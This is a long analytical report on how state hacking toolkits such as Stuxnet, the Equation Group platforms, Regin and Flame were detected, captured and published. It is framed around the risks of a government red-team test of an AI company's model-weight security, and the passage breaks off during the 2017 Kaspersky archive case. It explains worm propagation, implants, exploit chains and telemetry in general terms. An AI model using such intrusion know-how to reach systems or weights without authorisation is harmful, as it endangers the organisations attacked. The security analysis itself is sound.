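# How state hacking toolkits were exposed, and what a government test of an AI company would risk

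## State hacking toolkits and what it means for one to be exposed

A state hacking toolkit is the collection of software that a government agency, or a company working for one, uses to break into other people's computers and keep access to them. Agencies keep these toolkits secret, but since 2010 outsiders have found, stolen or published parts of several of the most advanced ones. The exposed software includes Stuxnet, which was built to sabotage industrial equipment in Iran, and a large set of tools that researchers trace to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Other attackers then used some of the published code in their own attacks.

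An AI company's most valuable possession is arguably its model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. A government that wants to know whether a foreign state could steal the weights might send its own team to attack the company, with the company's permission. If the team brings its real tools, it puts them on machines it does not control, and earlier exposures of state toolkits are the best evidence of what could happen to them.

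### One intrusion from start to finish

Suppose an intelligence service wants to read the mail of a foreign ministry. A clerk there uses a program with a mistake in the part that opens documents: a specially built file can make the program run instructions hidden inside it. The mistake is a *vulnerability*. The file is an *exploit*, meaning code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. If the program's maker has no patch for the flaw yet, both the flaw and the exploit go by the name *zero-day*. (The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) has much the same definition in a footnote.)

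Attackers often need more than one exploit because modern systems limit what a single program can access. They chain several together, using the first to run their code and the others to give that code more permissions. Coruna, an iPhone attack kit described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), contained 23 exploits and five complete chains.

An exploit may take only seconds to run, so to keep access, attackers use it to install an *implant*, malware that stays on the machine to spy on it or control it. Some services start with a small implant. *Equation Group* (2015), a study by the Moscow-based antivirus company Kaspersky, describes hackers it calls the Equation Group, who used one to check that they had reached the right victim before sending a bigger platform, for which Kaspersky found 35 plug-ins. The implant connects to a *command-and-control server*, which operators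 use to send it orders and collect the ministry's mail. The Equation Group ran more than 100 such servers.

To reach targets with no internet connection, a service may build a *worm*, malware that copies itself from machine to machine without an operator, for instance on USB sticks. Stuxnet was a worm for this reason. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the computers that programmed the target equipment were unlikely to have internet access, so Stuxnet's makers put all the sabotage code in the worm itself.

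The *toolkit* consists of exploits, implants and the software that supports them. Using it places parts of it on other people's computers. After the intrusion there may be a file in the ministry's mail archive, an implant on the clerk's disk or in memory, a record of odd connections in the network logs, and a server in a hosting company's data centre. Any of these can reveal the operation.

### Who builds toolkits, and why secrecy matters to them

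The best-documented builder of state hacking tools is the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, because the agency's own task force reported on the theft of its tools. The evidence on other agencies is more indirect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group* entry lists the United States as the group's suspected sponsor and adds that many people believe the NSA is behind it, perhaps with allies. The Intercept linked a spying platform called Regin to operations by the NSA and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2014) repeated that report in *Regin* but doubted the claim about one of the alleged victims.

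Private contractors also build hacking tools. CyberScoop named one such contractor, Trenchant, a unit of the US defence company L3Harris, when a court sentenced a former Trenchant executive for selling exploits to a Russian broker. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, cites a US indictment that ties the hacking group APT28 to Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. Researchers have linked another group, Buckeye, to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*.

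State hacking toolkits depend on secrecy because once a software maker learns of a flaw, it can write a patch that stops the exploit from working on every machine where the patch is installed. A government that finds a flaw therefore has to choose between warning the maker and keeping the flaw for its own operations. The United States has a formal procedure for making this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. *The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process Charter* (MDL, 2017) summarises the procedure's 2017 charter.

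A software flaw that is kept secret can stay usable for years. The RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, got rare access to data on more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016. Federal Times reported that the flaws stayed undetected for 6.9 years on average, while the median time to write a working exploit was 22 days. Secrecy can also fail without a leak, because somebody else may find the same flaw independently. Ablon (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, calls the share of flaws found this way in a given period the collision rate. RAND's figures describe software from a decade ago and more, and flaws may not last as long now.

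Implants lose value in a similar way. A security company that obtains a sample can update its products to detect it, and past victims can then search their machines for it. When WikiLeaks published CIA documents under the name Vault 7 in 2017, the agency had to shut down some intelligence operations, according to US officials quoted in Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*. The Trenchant executive, Peter Williams, admitted that his sales of eight exploit components had cost his employer $35 million. That figure comes from the US Justice Department's February 2026 press release, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

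### The steps of exposure

*Exposure* means any step by which someone outside the owner's control detects, obtains, identifies or publishes a tool. It is rarely a single event. Somebody first *detects* something, perhaps an antivirus alert or a computer that keeps crashing, without necessarily knowing the cause. They *capture* the tool when they get a copy of its code, called a sample. They must then *understand* what the sample does, which can take months if the code is encrypted. They may *link* it to other files that share its code, exploits or servers, and *attribute* the whole family to an organisation. Someone may *publish* the findings or the code, and someone other than the owner may *reuse* the code against new victims.

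The order of these steps varies, and a tool's exposure can stop at any of them. In March 2013 Kaspersky's software detected and blocked an Equation Group exploit aimed at one of its users, but two years later the company still had not captured a copy. Regin was captured before it was understood. Analysts had looked at individual components before anyone recognised the campaign, as Virus Bulletin's *Multi-staged, modular Regin tool enables stealthy surveillance* (2014) pointed out. Regin loads in five stages, all but the first of them encrypted, and Symantec's *Regin* explains that no single stage gives much idea of the whole.

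An extreme example is fast16, malware from 2005 that corrupts the results of engineering and physics calculations. Someone uploaded its main program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, and it sat there for nearly a decade. Only one engine flagged it, and with little confidence. In April 2017 the name "fast16" appeared in leaked NSA files, in a list of drivers that US operators might find on a target's machine. The note beside it read "Nothing to see here – carry on". Outsiders now had both a sample and a name, but nobody connected the two until SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) did so, using a file path that the programmers had left in the code. SentinelLABS still cannot identify all the programs that fast16 was meant to corrupt. Nobody has firmly established who made it either, though Schneier's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it "probably US in origin".

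### Five exposure routes

An exposure route is how a tool first left its owner's control or how someone first noticed it. Five routes account for most of the known cases.

*Spread* happens when a tool copies itself to machines its owner never meant to reach, where a user or technician may find it. For example, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet by late September 2010.

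*Telemetry* is the data and suspicious files that security software sends from customers' machines to its maker. It can expose a hacking tool even if the victim suspects nothing. Kaspersky learned most of what it knows about the Equation Group from telemetry.

In *forensics*, investigators who suspect an intrusion examine an organisation's disks, memory, logs and network traffic, and find the tool there. SecurityWeek's *Symantec Uncovers Stealthy Nation State Cyber Attack Platform* reported that Symantec got its first Regin file in December 2013 from a customer who wanted it analysed.

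*Rival capture* means that a foreign service obtains a tool used against it, or used where it can watch, and keeps the capture secret. Buckeye was attacking targets with Equation Group tools by March 2016, months before any of those tools became public. How the group got them is unknown, but the evidence in Symantec's *Buckeye* best fits the explanation that it rebuilt them from network traffic recorded during an Equation Group attack.

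*Theft* means taking tools from the place where the owner, its operators or a contractor keeps them. Some thefts end in a public dump. The Shadow Brokers, a group whose members remain unidentified, released NSA tools in 2016 and 2017, and Vault 7 came out in 2017. Williams sold his components privately, and no dump followed. O'Neill and Strohm (2025) of Bloomberg report that the charges against him covered April 2022 to August 2025.

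The boundaries are not sharp. Kaspersky found its first Equation Group module while studying a Regin infection on a computer in the Middle East, which looks more like forensics, but telemetry then helped it map a toolkit from that one file. "Theft" is also a loose label for the Shadow Brokers case, because the files may have come from an NSA staging server that someone broke into or from a remote computer where an employee had carelessly left them. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* leaves both possibilities open.

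The route by which a toolkit is exposed is separate from what happens afterward. A thief may dump stolen files publicly or sell them quietly. The CIA's task force wrote that if a state had taken the Vault 7 material and published nothing, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss". Reuse can follow any capture, with or without a dump. The ransomware WannaCry spread with an exploit from the Shadow Brokers' dump, while the Equation Group got hold of an exploit that another hacking group had used and then used it against government users in Afghanistan. Even perfect security for an agency's archive therefore does not protect the copies it sends into other people's networks.

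### The main cases

The dates of use below are those that investigators could establish, and the real periods may be longer.

| Tools | In use | Exposed | Route | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | June 2009 or earlier | June 2010 | Spread | Symantec |
| Regin | 2008 to 2011, again from 2013 | November 2014 | Forensics | Symantec |
| Equation Group platforms | 2001 or earlier, to at least 2014 | February 2015 | Telemetry | Kaspersky |
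| NSA tools released by the Shadow Brokers | Before August 2016 | August 2016 to April 2017 | Theft, with a dump | Symantec |
| CIA tools in Vault 7 | Not public; copied in spring 2016 | March 2017 | Theft, with a dump | CIA |
| Equation Group tools in Buckeye's hands | March 2016 to at least September 2018 | May 2019 | Rival capture (probable) | Symantec |
| Trenchant exploit components | Taken between April 2022 and August 2025 | October 2025 | Theft, no dump | O'Neill and Strohm |
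| Coruna | 2025 or earlier | March 2026 | Unproven, possibly theft | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| fast16 | Built in 2005 | April 2026 | Unknown | SentinelLABS |

### Why the known cases mislead

Such a table can include only tools that someone has found, and there are signs that many are missing. Kaspersky had samples from only four major versions of the Equation Group's small first implant, although the version numbers went up to 13, and concluded that it was probably seeing "only a small part of the group's activity". It counted just over 500 victims but guessed that there were tens of thousands, because the implants could delete themselves. Symantec thought many Regin components remained undiscovered. In RAND's data, 40 percent of the zero-days were still unknown to the public.

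So nobody can tell from these cases how often a tool gets exposed or which route is most common. Noisy tools such as worms are probably overrepresented, and captures by rival services are almost certainly underrepresented, because a service that captures a tool has every reason to hide it.

Security companies add a second filter when they choose what to publish. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 629 of these companies' public reports from 2009 to 2018. They argue that the reports work largely as advertising, with firms writing about unusual techniques, famous victims or notorious attackers to impress customers. Only 13 percent of the reports discussed attacks on civil society groups, which rarely buy expensive protection. When the companies attributed such attacks, they named China, Russia or Iran 88 percent of the time.

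Despite that pattern, every row of the table concerns tools that somebody has tied to the United States or its allies. This is partly because technically striking tools make good advertising for the companies that report on them, whoever built the tools, because Kaspersky has its headquarters in Moscow, and because the two big dumps happened to involve American agencies. The table doesn't show that Americans guard their tools worse than others do, since Russian and Chinese tools are exposed too. The same study counted 57 commercial reports on APT28 alone.

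The companies' nationalities also affect how others read their work. After SentinelLABS, the research arm of an American firm, published its work on fast16, Antiy, a Chinese competitor, replied with *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*.

Prosecutors and anonymous insiders supply much of the rest, and they have interests of their own. The US attorney in the Williams case said that his tools would have let Russia into "millions of digital devices". Prosecutors often make such claims at sentencing. This one may well be true, but the press release gives no technical detail that outsiders could use to check it. The claim that Trenchant built at least part of Coruna comes from two former L3Harris employees who spoke anonymously to TechCrunch, as Schneier (2026) relates in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*. Both knew the company's iPhone tools, which makes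 their claim somewhat more credible.

The CIA's task force report deserves more trust than most of this material because the task force was criticising its own agency in a document meant for internal use. The task force could not say how much the thief had taken, and estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

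## How Stuxnet was found after spreading beyond its target

Stuxnet was exposed before any of the other tools described so far. Outsiders can trace its path in unusual detail because every copy contained a list of the computers it had passed through. These lists contradict American officials' explanation of how the worm spread beyond its target.

### Why Natanz called for a worm

Stuxnet's target was almost certainly the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues analyzed an early version in *Stuxnet 0.5* and found that it searched for equipment labels matching the plant's layout. Natanz enriches uranium in groups of 164 linked centrifuges, which are tall tubes that spin at supersonic speed. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run the valves and motors. Engineers program these controllers on ordinary Windows computers,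 using Siemens software called Step 7. The attackers had to get onto one of those Windows computers to change what the centrifuges did.

That was hard because such computers are often cut off even from the company's own network (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011, *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*). Because of this separation, called an air gap, Stuxnet had to be a worm that could work without an operator.

People still carry files across air gaps. Zetter's *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon* describes how the attackers infected outside companies that were probably contractors for Natanz, and counted on an employee to unknowingly bring the worm in on a USB stick.

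The attackers may earlier have had a courier who knew at least part of what he was doing. Antiy's *Extracting Defense Principles from Overlooked Details* (2026) repeats press reports that an engineer working with Dutch intelligence carried the first version into Natanz in 2007. He died in January 2009, and by Antiy's account the American and Israeli teams gave Stuxnet the ability to spread by itself that spring. Antiy's account is second-hand and openly hostile to the operation, but the industrial-control specialist Ralph Langner had inferred something similar from the code. In a passage reposted by Quotables (2018), he suggests that the attackers made the worm spread by itself because they had lost their way of infecting authorised staff directly, or because new people whom they couldn't reach had installed the equipment.

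### How it got from one machine to the next

The versions of 2009 and 2010 had several ways of copying themselves, suited to different gaps between machines.

Removable drives carried the worm to computers with no network connection. The June 2009 version relied on Autorun, a Windows feature that can start a program when someone plugs in a drive. From March 2010 Stuxnet used a zero-day in the way Windows displays shortcut files, a flaw that the Equation Group's Fanny worm also exploited. Opening the drive's folder was enough to run the worm.

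Inside a local network, Stuxnet could spread through a flaw in the print spooler, the Windows service that queues documents for printers. The flaw let one computer place a file in another's system folder. The security magazine *Hakin9* had published it in April 2009, but Microsoft didn't patch it until September 2010. The worm could also use the permissions of whoever was logged in to copy itself into network shares, which are folders that one computer opens to others. A third method used a two-year-old flaw that already had a patch, so it worked only on machines whose owners hadn't installed it.

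Stuxnet's most targeted way of spreading was through Step 7 project files. A project holds the instructions for a particular plant's controllers (PLCs), and engineers share projects by email or USB stick. Stuxnet added itself to the project folder so that opening the project also ran the worm. Because the people who open these files program PLCs, this method led the worm towards its target even without the others.

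Infected machines on the same network also compared their versions of Stuxnet and shared the newest one. An update could therefore reach a computer with no internet access if another machine on its network had received it.

Stuxnet also had built-in limits on its spread. Falliere and colleagues found that the copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers, that by default an infection more than 21 days old no longer spread to new sticks, and that the worm had an end date of 24 June 2012. But before installing itself on a computer, it checked only the Windows version, the date and a marker that blocked installation, not the computer's location. Only the sabotage code looked for specific equipment, so computers elsewhere were infected without suffering the damage, unlike those later hit by NotPetya.

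### What the infection logs show

Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the time, the computer's name and its network domain name to a log it carried. The 2010 versions also recorded network addresses. Each new copy included the whole log, so a single recovered file shows the chain of infected machines back to the first one.

By February 2011, Symantec's researchers had collected 3,280 different samples, covering three versions. From the logs, they reconstructed about 12,000 infections and traced them all to ten starting points in five organisations, each with a presence in Iran. The attackers had hit one organisation three times, another twice and the other three once each. These eight attacks produced ten starting points because the last one infected three computers at the same organisation.

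Symantec did not name the five, but Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) did, after its researchers had spent two years collecting more than 2,000 files. Four were Iranian firms that build or install industrial control systems: Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control Gostar Jahed. Kaspersky inferred some of these names by matching short domain names to company websites. It could not decide between two candidates for the fifth, but thought Kalaye Electric, which made Iran's centrifuges, was more likely.

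The March 2010 version of Stuxnet was mostly responsible for exposing the operation, accounting for 69% of the traced infections. The attackers released it at Behpajooh on 23 March and nowhere else that researchers know of. The April 2010 version spread far less despite having almost identical code, so the code alone can't explain the difference. Kaspersky attributes it to where the worm went next. On 24 April, the March version spread from Behpajooh to a network that probably belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, which does business with dozens of other companies. It infected thousands of computers within two or three months, and by July this branch had reached firms in Russia and Belarus. By contrast, Kaspersky has no logs of the worm spreading from Neda or Control Gostar Jahed to other companies.

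The logs cover only copies that somebody recovered. To count infected machines more broadly, Symantec got permission to redirect the worm's two command-and-control domains to its own computers in Dublin and recorded which machines connected, according to iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected*. Between 20 July and 29 September 2010, about 100,000 machines connected from more than 155 countries, about 60% of them in Iran. The real total was higher, because machines behind an air gap could not connect. From 22 August, Symantec also saw no new infections from Iran, probably because the country had started to block the connections.

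### The customer whose computers kept restarting

Sergey Ulasen led the search at VirusBlokAda, the small antivirus company in Belarus that found Stuxnet. He later joined Eugene Kaspersky's company, and Kaspersky (2011) interviewed him in *The Man Who Found Stuxnet*. Ulasen said his support staff had passed him an odd case from Iran, where a customer's computers kept crashing to the blue Windows error screen and restarting.

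Ulasen first suspected that a bad setting or a conflict between two programs was causing the crashes. Then he learned that many other computers on the same network were crashing too, including some with a fresh installation of Windows, which had no old settings or leftover programs that could cause the problem. He concluded that the cause was malware hiding from his company's normal scans.

The Iranian who had reported the fault was a security expert and a friend of Ulasen's who had him on his instant-messaging list. Ulasen later wondered how things would have turned out without that connection. The two men spent a Saturday on the phone while Ulasen was at a wedding reception, but made no progress. On Monday, Ulasen connected remotely to one of the infected machines and, after much work, found the files.

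Some of the worm's files were drivers, low-level programs that Windows trusts, and they carried a genuine but evidently stolen digital certificate from the hardware maker Realtek. The worm also got into fully patched Windows computers, so it must have used a zero-day. VirusBlokAda tried to reach Microsoft and Realtek, received no proper response, and published its findings on its website and a security forum. Symantec's timeline dates VirusBlokAda's report to 17 June 2010.

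Researchers took longer to understand Stuxnet than to detect it. Another researcher, Frank Boldewin, noticed its connection to Siemens software, and for some weeks people thought it was a tool for stealing industrial designs. Symantec reported on 6 August that Stuxnet could alter the code on a PLC and hide the change. Symantec also found that its archive already held a sample from June 2009, according to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), a post announcing its analysis.

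### Was it the spread or the fault?

Stuxnet's discovery sounds like forensics, since an investigator traced a victim's problem to malware. *Another Stuxnet Post* (Schneier, 2012) quotes Larry Constantine, who helped design some of Siemens' Step 7 tools, as saying that the discovery "had nothing to do with its being widespread". Constantine points out that VirusBlokAda found Stuxnet on computers in Iran that the company was supporting anyway.

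Constantine would be right if the customer was one of the five organisations where the attackers released the worm. This remains possible, because Ulasen didn't name the customer and his friend asked not to be named in any report. If the customer was anyone else, Stuxnet must have spread beyond those five organisations before it crashed the customer's computers.

A fault alone did not expose Stuxnet at Neda. In July 2009, about two weeks after the worm reached the company, an engineer there wrote on a Siemens user forum that every PC at the company was showing the same error in a Step 7 file. He had noticed that the error appeared when files were moved by USB stick but not by CD, and he suspected a virus. He was right about nearly everything, but he and his colleagues scanned their machines and found nothing. Zetter saw no sign in the thread that they ever solved the problem. Eleven months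 later, a fault elsewhere led to the worm's discovery.

A malfunction prompted the June 2010 search, which succeeded largely through luck. The machines were freshly installed, and a persistent customer knew a malware analyst personally. Most victims would have had neither advantage, but the more networks Stuxnet reached, the more likely it was that one of them would.

### Did it escape from Natanz?

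*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, David Sanger's June 2012 article in the *New York Times* (also published in The Irish Times as *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*), drew on 18 months of interviews with anonymous American, European and Israeli officials. According to these officials, the United States and Israel built the worm together and never meant it to leave the machines at Natanz. In the summer of 2010, intelligence and military chiefs told President Obama that an error in the code had let it spread to an engineer's computer connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer left the plant and went online, the worm began copying itself around the world. One briefer thought the Israelis had modified the code.

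Grooten (2014) reports in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* that Symantec's Liam O'Murchu concluded from the infection logs that all the infections began outside Natanz. This doesn't fit the account that the worm spread outward from the plant. The largest branch of infections spread directly from Behpajooh's network to the steel company's.

Constantine had made further objections two years before. He said that Stuxnet could spread only over local networks and removable media, not over the open internet, and Symantec's analysis supports this. He also argued that the code on a PLC was only the sabotage part, so a PLC could not have infected a laptop. That is a fair objection to Sanger's wording, but an engineer's laptop could have caught the worm from another Windows machine in the plant. Constantine was wrong to say that Stuxnet was never widespread, since it infected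 100,000 machines. In a comment under Schneier's post, he granted that he might have some details wrong.

The officials who spoke to Sanger were well placed to know who built Stuxnet, what they wanted from it and what the president heard, but their account of how it spread is less reliable. The briefing took place within days of the supposed escape, the briefers were unsure who had changed what, and American officials had an obvious interest in blaming an ally. Their dates are also doubtful. They told Sanger that a new version brought down just under 1,000 centrifuges within a week of the briefing, in the summer of 2010. Zetter reports that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell by 984 between June and November 2009. If both figures describe the same loss, it happened before the briefing, not after it as the officials said.

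The logs show where the recovered copies started and, if the computers' clocks were right, when they started. But McDonald and colleagues write that there were other versions of Stuxnet that nobody has recovered, so the logs are incomplete, and a copy may also have left Natanz on somebody's laptop. Such a copy would not have been the source of the outbreak that researchers traced.

The logs can't show whether anyone made a mistake. Kaspersky blames "certain errors or design flaws", but a worm that doesn't check where it is will spread to a steelworks without any error in its code. Falliere and colleagues suggest that the attackers may have accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach the target. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) goes further and speculates that by then the attackers no longer cared much about being detected. The limits on USB copies and the end date count somewhat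 against this, because people indifferent to discovery probably wouldn't have included them. More likely, the attackers chose to spread the worm aggressively around Natanz and overestimated how well these limits would contain it.

### The version that hardly spread

The closest comparison is an older version, Stuxnet 0.5, which damaged centrifuges by closing valves. It spread only through Step 7 project files and exploited no flaws in Microsoft's software. Its command-and-control servers, which were disguised as an advertising agency, date from 2005. An unidentified person submitted a copy to VirusTotal in November 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was until Symantec identified it about five years later, long after its stop date of 4 July 2009.

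| Version | Date | Ways of spreading | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | In use by November 2007 | Step 7 project files | Unrecognised for about five years |
| 1.001 | Built 22 June 2009 | Step 7 files, Autorun on removable drives, local networks | Unrecognised for about a year |
| 1.100 | Built 1 March 2010 | Step 7 files, shortcut flaw on removable drives, local networks | 69% of traced infections; worm discovered on or before 17 June 2010 |
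| 1.101 | Built 14 April 2010 | Same as 1.100 | Far fewer traced infections than 1.100 |

Twenty days after installation, Stuxnet 0.5 deliberately crashed the computer, forcing a restart through the blue error screen. The same symptom later caught Ulasen's attention, but no known investigation followed these earlier crashes. The malware industry had a copy of the file the whole time but no reason to examine it until later versions had made Stuxnet famous and their code had hinted at a predecessor. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes a passage calling it strange that the more sophisticated attack came first, while the simpler one was "discovered in comparatively short order".

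The comparison is only suggestive, because the versions differed in other ways. The 2010 versions contained a Windows zero-day and stolen certificates, which made them far more interesting to anyone who examined them. They may also have crashed more machines, for reasons Ulasen didn't explain. Nobody knows how many computers Stuxnet 0.5 infected.

Still, a simple calculation shows how much spread can raise the risk of discovery. Suppose one affected organisation in a thousand would trace a strange fault to the malware behind it. This figure is invented, but the Neda case suggests that the true one is low. If the worm stays inside five organisations, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 0.5%. With 500 organisations, it is 39%. I count organisations rather than computers because machines on one network usually share the same technicians. Symantec's logs contain 1,800 domain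 names, although Stuxnet may have reached some of those after June 2010. At any similarly low rate, wider spread raised the risk of discovery many times over, even if nobody at Natanz noticed anything.

The attackers took that risk because they had no reliable way to put software on an isolated machine. A government team testing an AI company with the company's permission could ask for access, so it would have little reason to release anything that copies itself.

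A worm can still stay hidden for a long time. The June 2009 version of Stuxnet could spread in most of the ways later versions did, but it went unrecognised for a year. fast16, which could also copy itself across a network, stayed hidden for about two decades.

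## How antivirus telemetry revealed the Equation Group

Kaspersky mapped the Equation Group's toolkit largely from telemetry that its antivirus software was already sending. Most of the group's victims had no crashes to report, unlike the customer whose request for help with crashing computers led VirusBlokAda to Stuxnet. Kaspersky's system also collected unreleased tools from an NSA employee's home computer, and what happened to them afterwards is disputed.

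### From an alert to a new rule

Antivirus software checks files and program behaviour against a set of rules. A signature describes the contents of a known malicious file, such as a particular sequence of bytes. A behaviour rule describes actions, such as a document reader changing system files. When a rule matches, the software usually blocks the file and, if the customer has agreed to share data, sends a report to the vendor.

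The report can be quite small. Kaspersky's introduction to its system, the Kaspersky Security Network, lists details such as which file did something suspicious, where it came from and which program launched it. Vendors also collect a file's *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, which is the same for identical files on any machine. According to the introduction, the network collects information about files, not the files themselves. But Kaspersky explained in October 2017 that its products also have a setting that automatically submits samples of new malware.

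The vendor's computers try to classify each file automatically, and analysts examine some of the files that remain unclassified. If a file is malicious, every customer gets the new information within minutes, according to Kaspersky (2018). If there is too little information for a verdict, Kaspersky's system recalculates the file's rating when more reports arrive. Once analysts understand a sample, they can write a new rule for every customer's machine and search the stored reports for earlier traces. A file that passes every check on the day of the attack may therefore expose the operation years later.

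New antivirus signatures often flag the wrong files. Analysts can test them as "silent" signatures, which report to the vendor without alerting the customer. Kaspersky's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* lists one signature for Equation Group malware that fired once that month and another that fired 1,472,919 times. The company attributed the huge numbers to false alarms.

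A vendor may learn very little even from a correct alert. Kaspersky's automatic systems blacklisted the Equation Group's Fanny worm in December 2008, about five months after its developers apparently built it, but the company didn't publicly link Fanny to the group until 2015.

Telemetry shows much less about each victim than forensics does. A vendor sees thousands of machines, but only those of its own customers, and it often knows just a file name, a hash and a country for each. The victims may never find out what the vendor has discovered.

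### One computer with too many infections

Kaspersky found its first Equation Group module on a computer with so many infections that researchers named it the "Magnet of Threats". The computer also carried malware from five spying campaigns, including Regin, but the module belonged to none of them. Kaspersky traced the module to a larger platform, EquationDrug, and then found the group's other tools by looking for similar files and for malware that contacted the same servers.

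Kaspersky published the results in February 2015. It did not name the NSA, but Reuters did so the same day, citing former US intelligence officials, as The Intercept (2015) reported. These were the main tools:

| Tool | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| EquationLaser | About 2001 to 2004 | Early implant for Windows 95 and 98 |
| EquationDrug | 2003 to 2013 | Large spying platform that accepted plug-ins |
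| DoubleFantasy | Samples from 2009 and 2010 | Small implant that checked whether a victim was worth more effort |
| Fanny | 2008 | Worm that mapped networks with no internet connection |
| GrayFish | 2008 onwards | Successor to EquationDrug for newer versions of Windows |

These tools were hard to collect. GrayFish, for example, stored its modules encrypted in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, and put no malicious program files on the disk. It derived the key from an identification number of the victim's Windows folder, so a vendor that received the encrypted modules without that number could not have read them.

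The group was also careful about whom it attacked. On hacked discussion forums, its code targeted only visitors who had logged in, and it skipped certain internet addresses in Jordan, Turkey and Egypt. In 2013 and 2014 the group used advertisements on popular Middle Eastern websites to attack several Kaspersky customers. The antivirus software blocked the exploits and its telemetry revealed the attack, but analysts could not download the malware that would have come next because the address no longer worked for them.

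Kaspersky's most unusual finding was two plug-ins that could rewrite a hard drive's *firmware*, the built-in software that controls it. The first, apparently built in 2010, worked on six categories of drive, and the second, from 2013, worked on twelve, which covered most of the big manufacturers. Malicious firmware survives even if the owner formats the disk and reinstalls Windows, and it can maintain a storage area hidden from Windows.

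Antivirus software can't check a hard drive's firmware for this infection, because most drives have a command for writing firmware but none for reading it back. Kaspersky learned of the technique by capturing the plug-ins that rewrote the firmware. It identified only a few victims and concluded that the attackers saved the method for their most valuable targets. That is plausible, but an infection that nobody can scan for would look rare even if it were common.

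### Sinkholing and the number of victims

Kaspersky reached its figure of just over 500 victims by combining telemetry with *sinkholing*. An implant contains the domain names of its command-and-control servers. Owners rent these names for a limited time, and if they let one expire, a researcher can register it and point it to their own computer. Infected machines then contact that computer, so the researcher can count them and see roughly where they are. Researchers can also ask for control of a domain that is still active, as Symantec did with the domains Stuxnet used.

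By February 2015 Kaspersky controlled about two dozen of the group's 300 or so domains. One was used by the Fanny worm, and infected machines were still contacting it more than six years after the worm was created. A domain controlled this way, called a sinkhole, records the infected machines that contact it, whatever antivirus they run, if any. But it misses machines that are offline or whose implants use a different domain, and it doesn't capture a copy of the implant.

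A sinkhole can point to a tool that nobody has captured. One Kaspersky sinkhole received connections from many machines in China whose messages identified them as Apple Macs. The messages had the same format as DoubleFantasy's, so Kaspersky inferred that a Mac version of the malware existed, although all the samples it had were for Windows.

Published counts of the affected countries differ. Kaspersky reported victims in more than 30 countries in its February 2015 study and later wrote of more than 40. The Council on Foreign Relations, summarizing Kaspersky's findings, lists about 500 infected systems in at least 42 countries.

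All of these figures are probably far too low. The programmers left a few labels from 2008 in the code, each with a date and what looks like a running number. That number rose by about 4,500 between 30 July and 16 October. If it went up by one with each infection, the group was infecting machines at roughly the rate Kaspersky estimated, 2,000 a month. At that rate, it would have infected more than 500 machines in about a week. Some of these machines may have carried an implant only briefly, since the operators removed it from victims who didn't interest them.

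### How old file names exposed Flame

Flame, another spying toolkit, came to light in 2012 while Kaspersky was searching for different malware, nicknamed Wiper, that had been erasing data from computers in Iran. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had requested the search.

The researchers examined disks that Wiper had erased. On one, they recovered a deleted registry entry that pointed to a temporary file with a name beginning "~DF". The file contained only garbage, but the name reminded them of Duqu, spying malware related to Stuxnet. Kaspersky's *What was that Wiper thing?* recounts that they searched their telemetry for similar names and found one on an unusually large number of machines. That file also looked like junk, until someone noticed that its opening bytes resembled those of a Duqu file. They broke its weak encryption and found what seemed to be a log of intercepted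 network traffic. Other files with the same date led them to Flame, but they never found Wiper.

Flame had been in use for more than two years without any security software detecting it, according to Kaspersky (2012). But security companies had received traces of it much earlier. Gizmodo Australia, reprinting a Wired article, reported that one of Flame's file names had appeared on a Kaspersky customer's machine in Lebanon in August 2010. Another security company, Webroot, had recorded the same name in Iran that March. Kaspersky's *The Flame* describes a module that Flame's operators could send to remove every trace of the malware from an infected computer, but the module didn't remove file names already in a vendor's records.

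Kaspersky estimated that Flame had infected about 1,000 machines by counting its own infected customers and scaling up to cover those of other vendors. This method works only if Flame infected every vendor's customers at a similar rate. Iran's computer emergency team also found the toolkit, and said it had given selected organisations a detector for it in early May, weeks before Kaspersky's announcement, so Flame would probably have become public anyway.

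### The archive on a home computer

In October 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Russian government hackers had stolen NSA secrets in 2015 that a contractor had put on his home computer. DW's *Russian hackers stole US secrets from NSA* (2017) says the stolen material included code the agency used for spying. Arab News' *Russian hackers get US cyber defense details from NSA* (2017) says the hackers may have identified the files through the contractor's Kaspersky antivirus software.

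Kaspersky searched its old alerts and found a case that seemed to match, except that it dated from 2014. On 11 September that year, a home version of its software in the United States, with automatic sample submission turned on, began to detect Equation Group malware. The file paths suggested that one of the malware's developers had plugged in removable drives. Kaspersky's signatures detected programs on those drives, as well as a compressed archive that contained many files.

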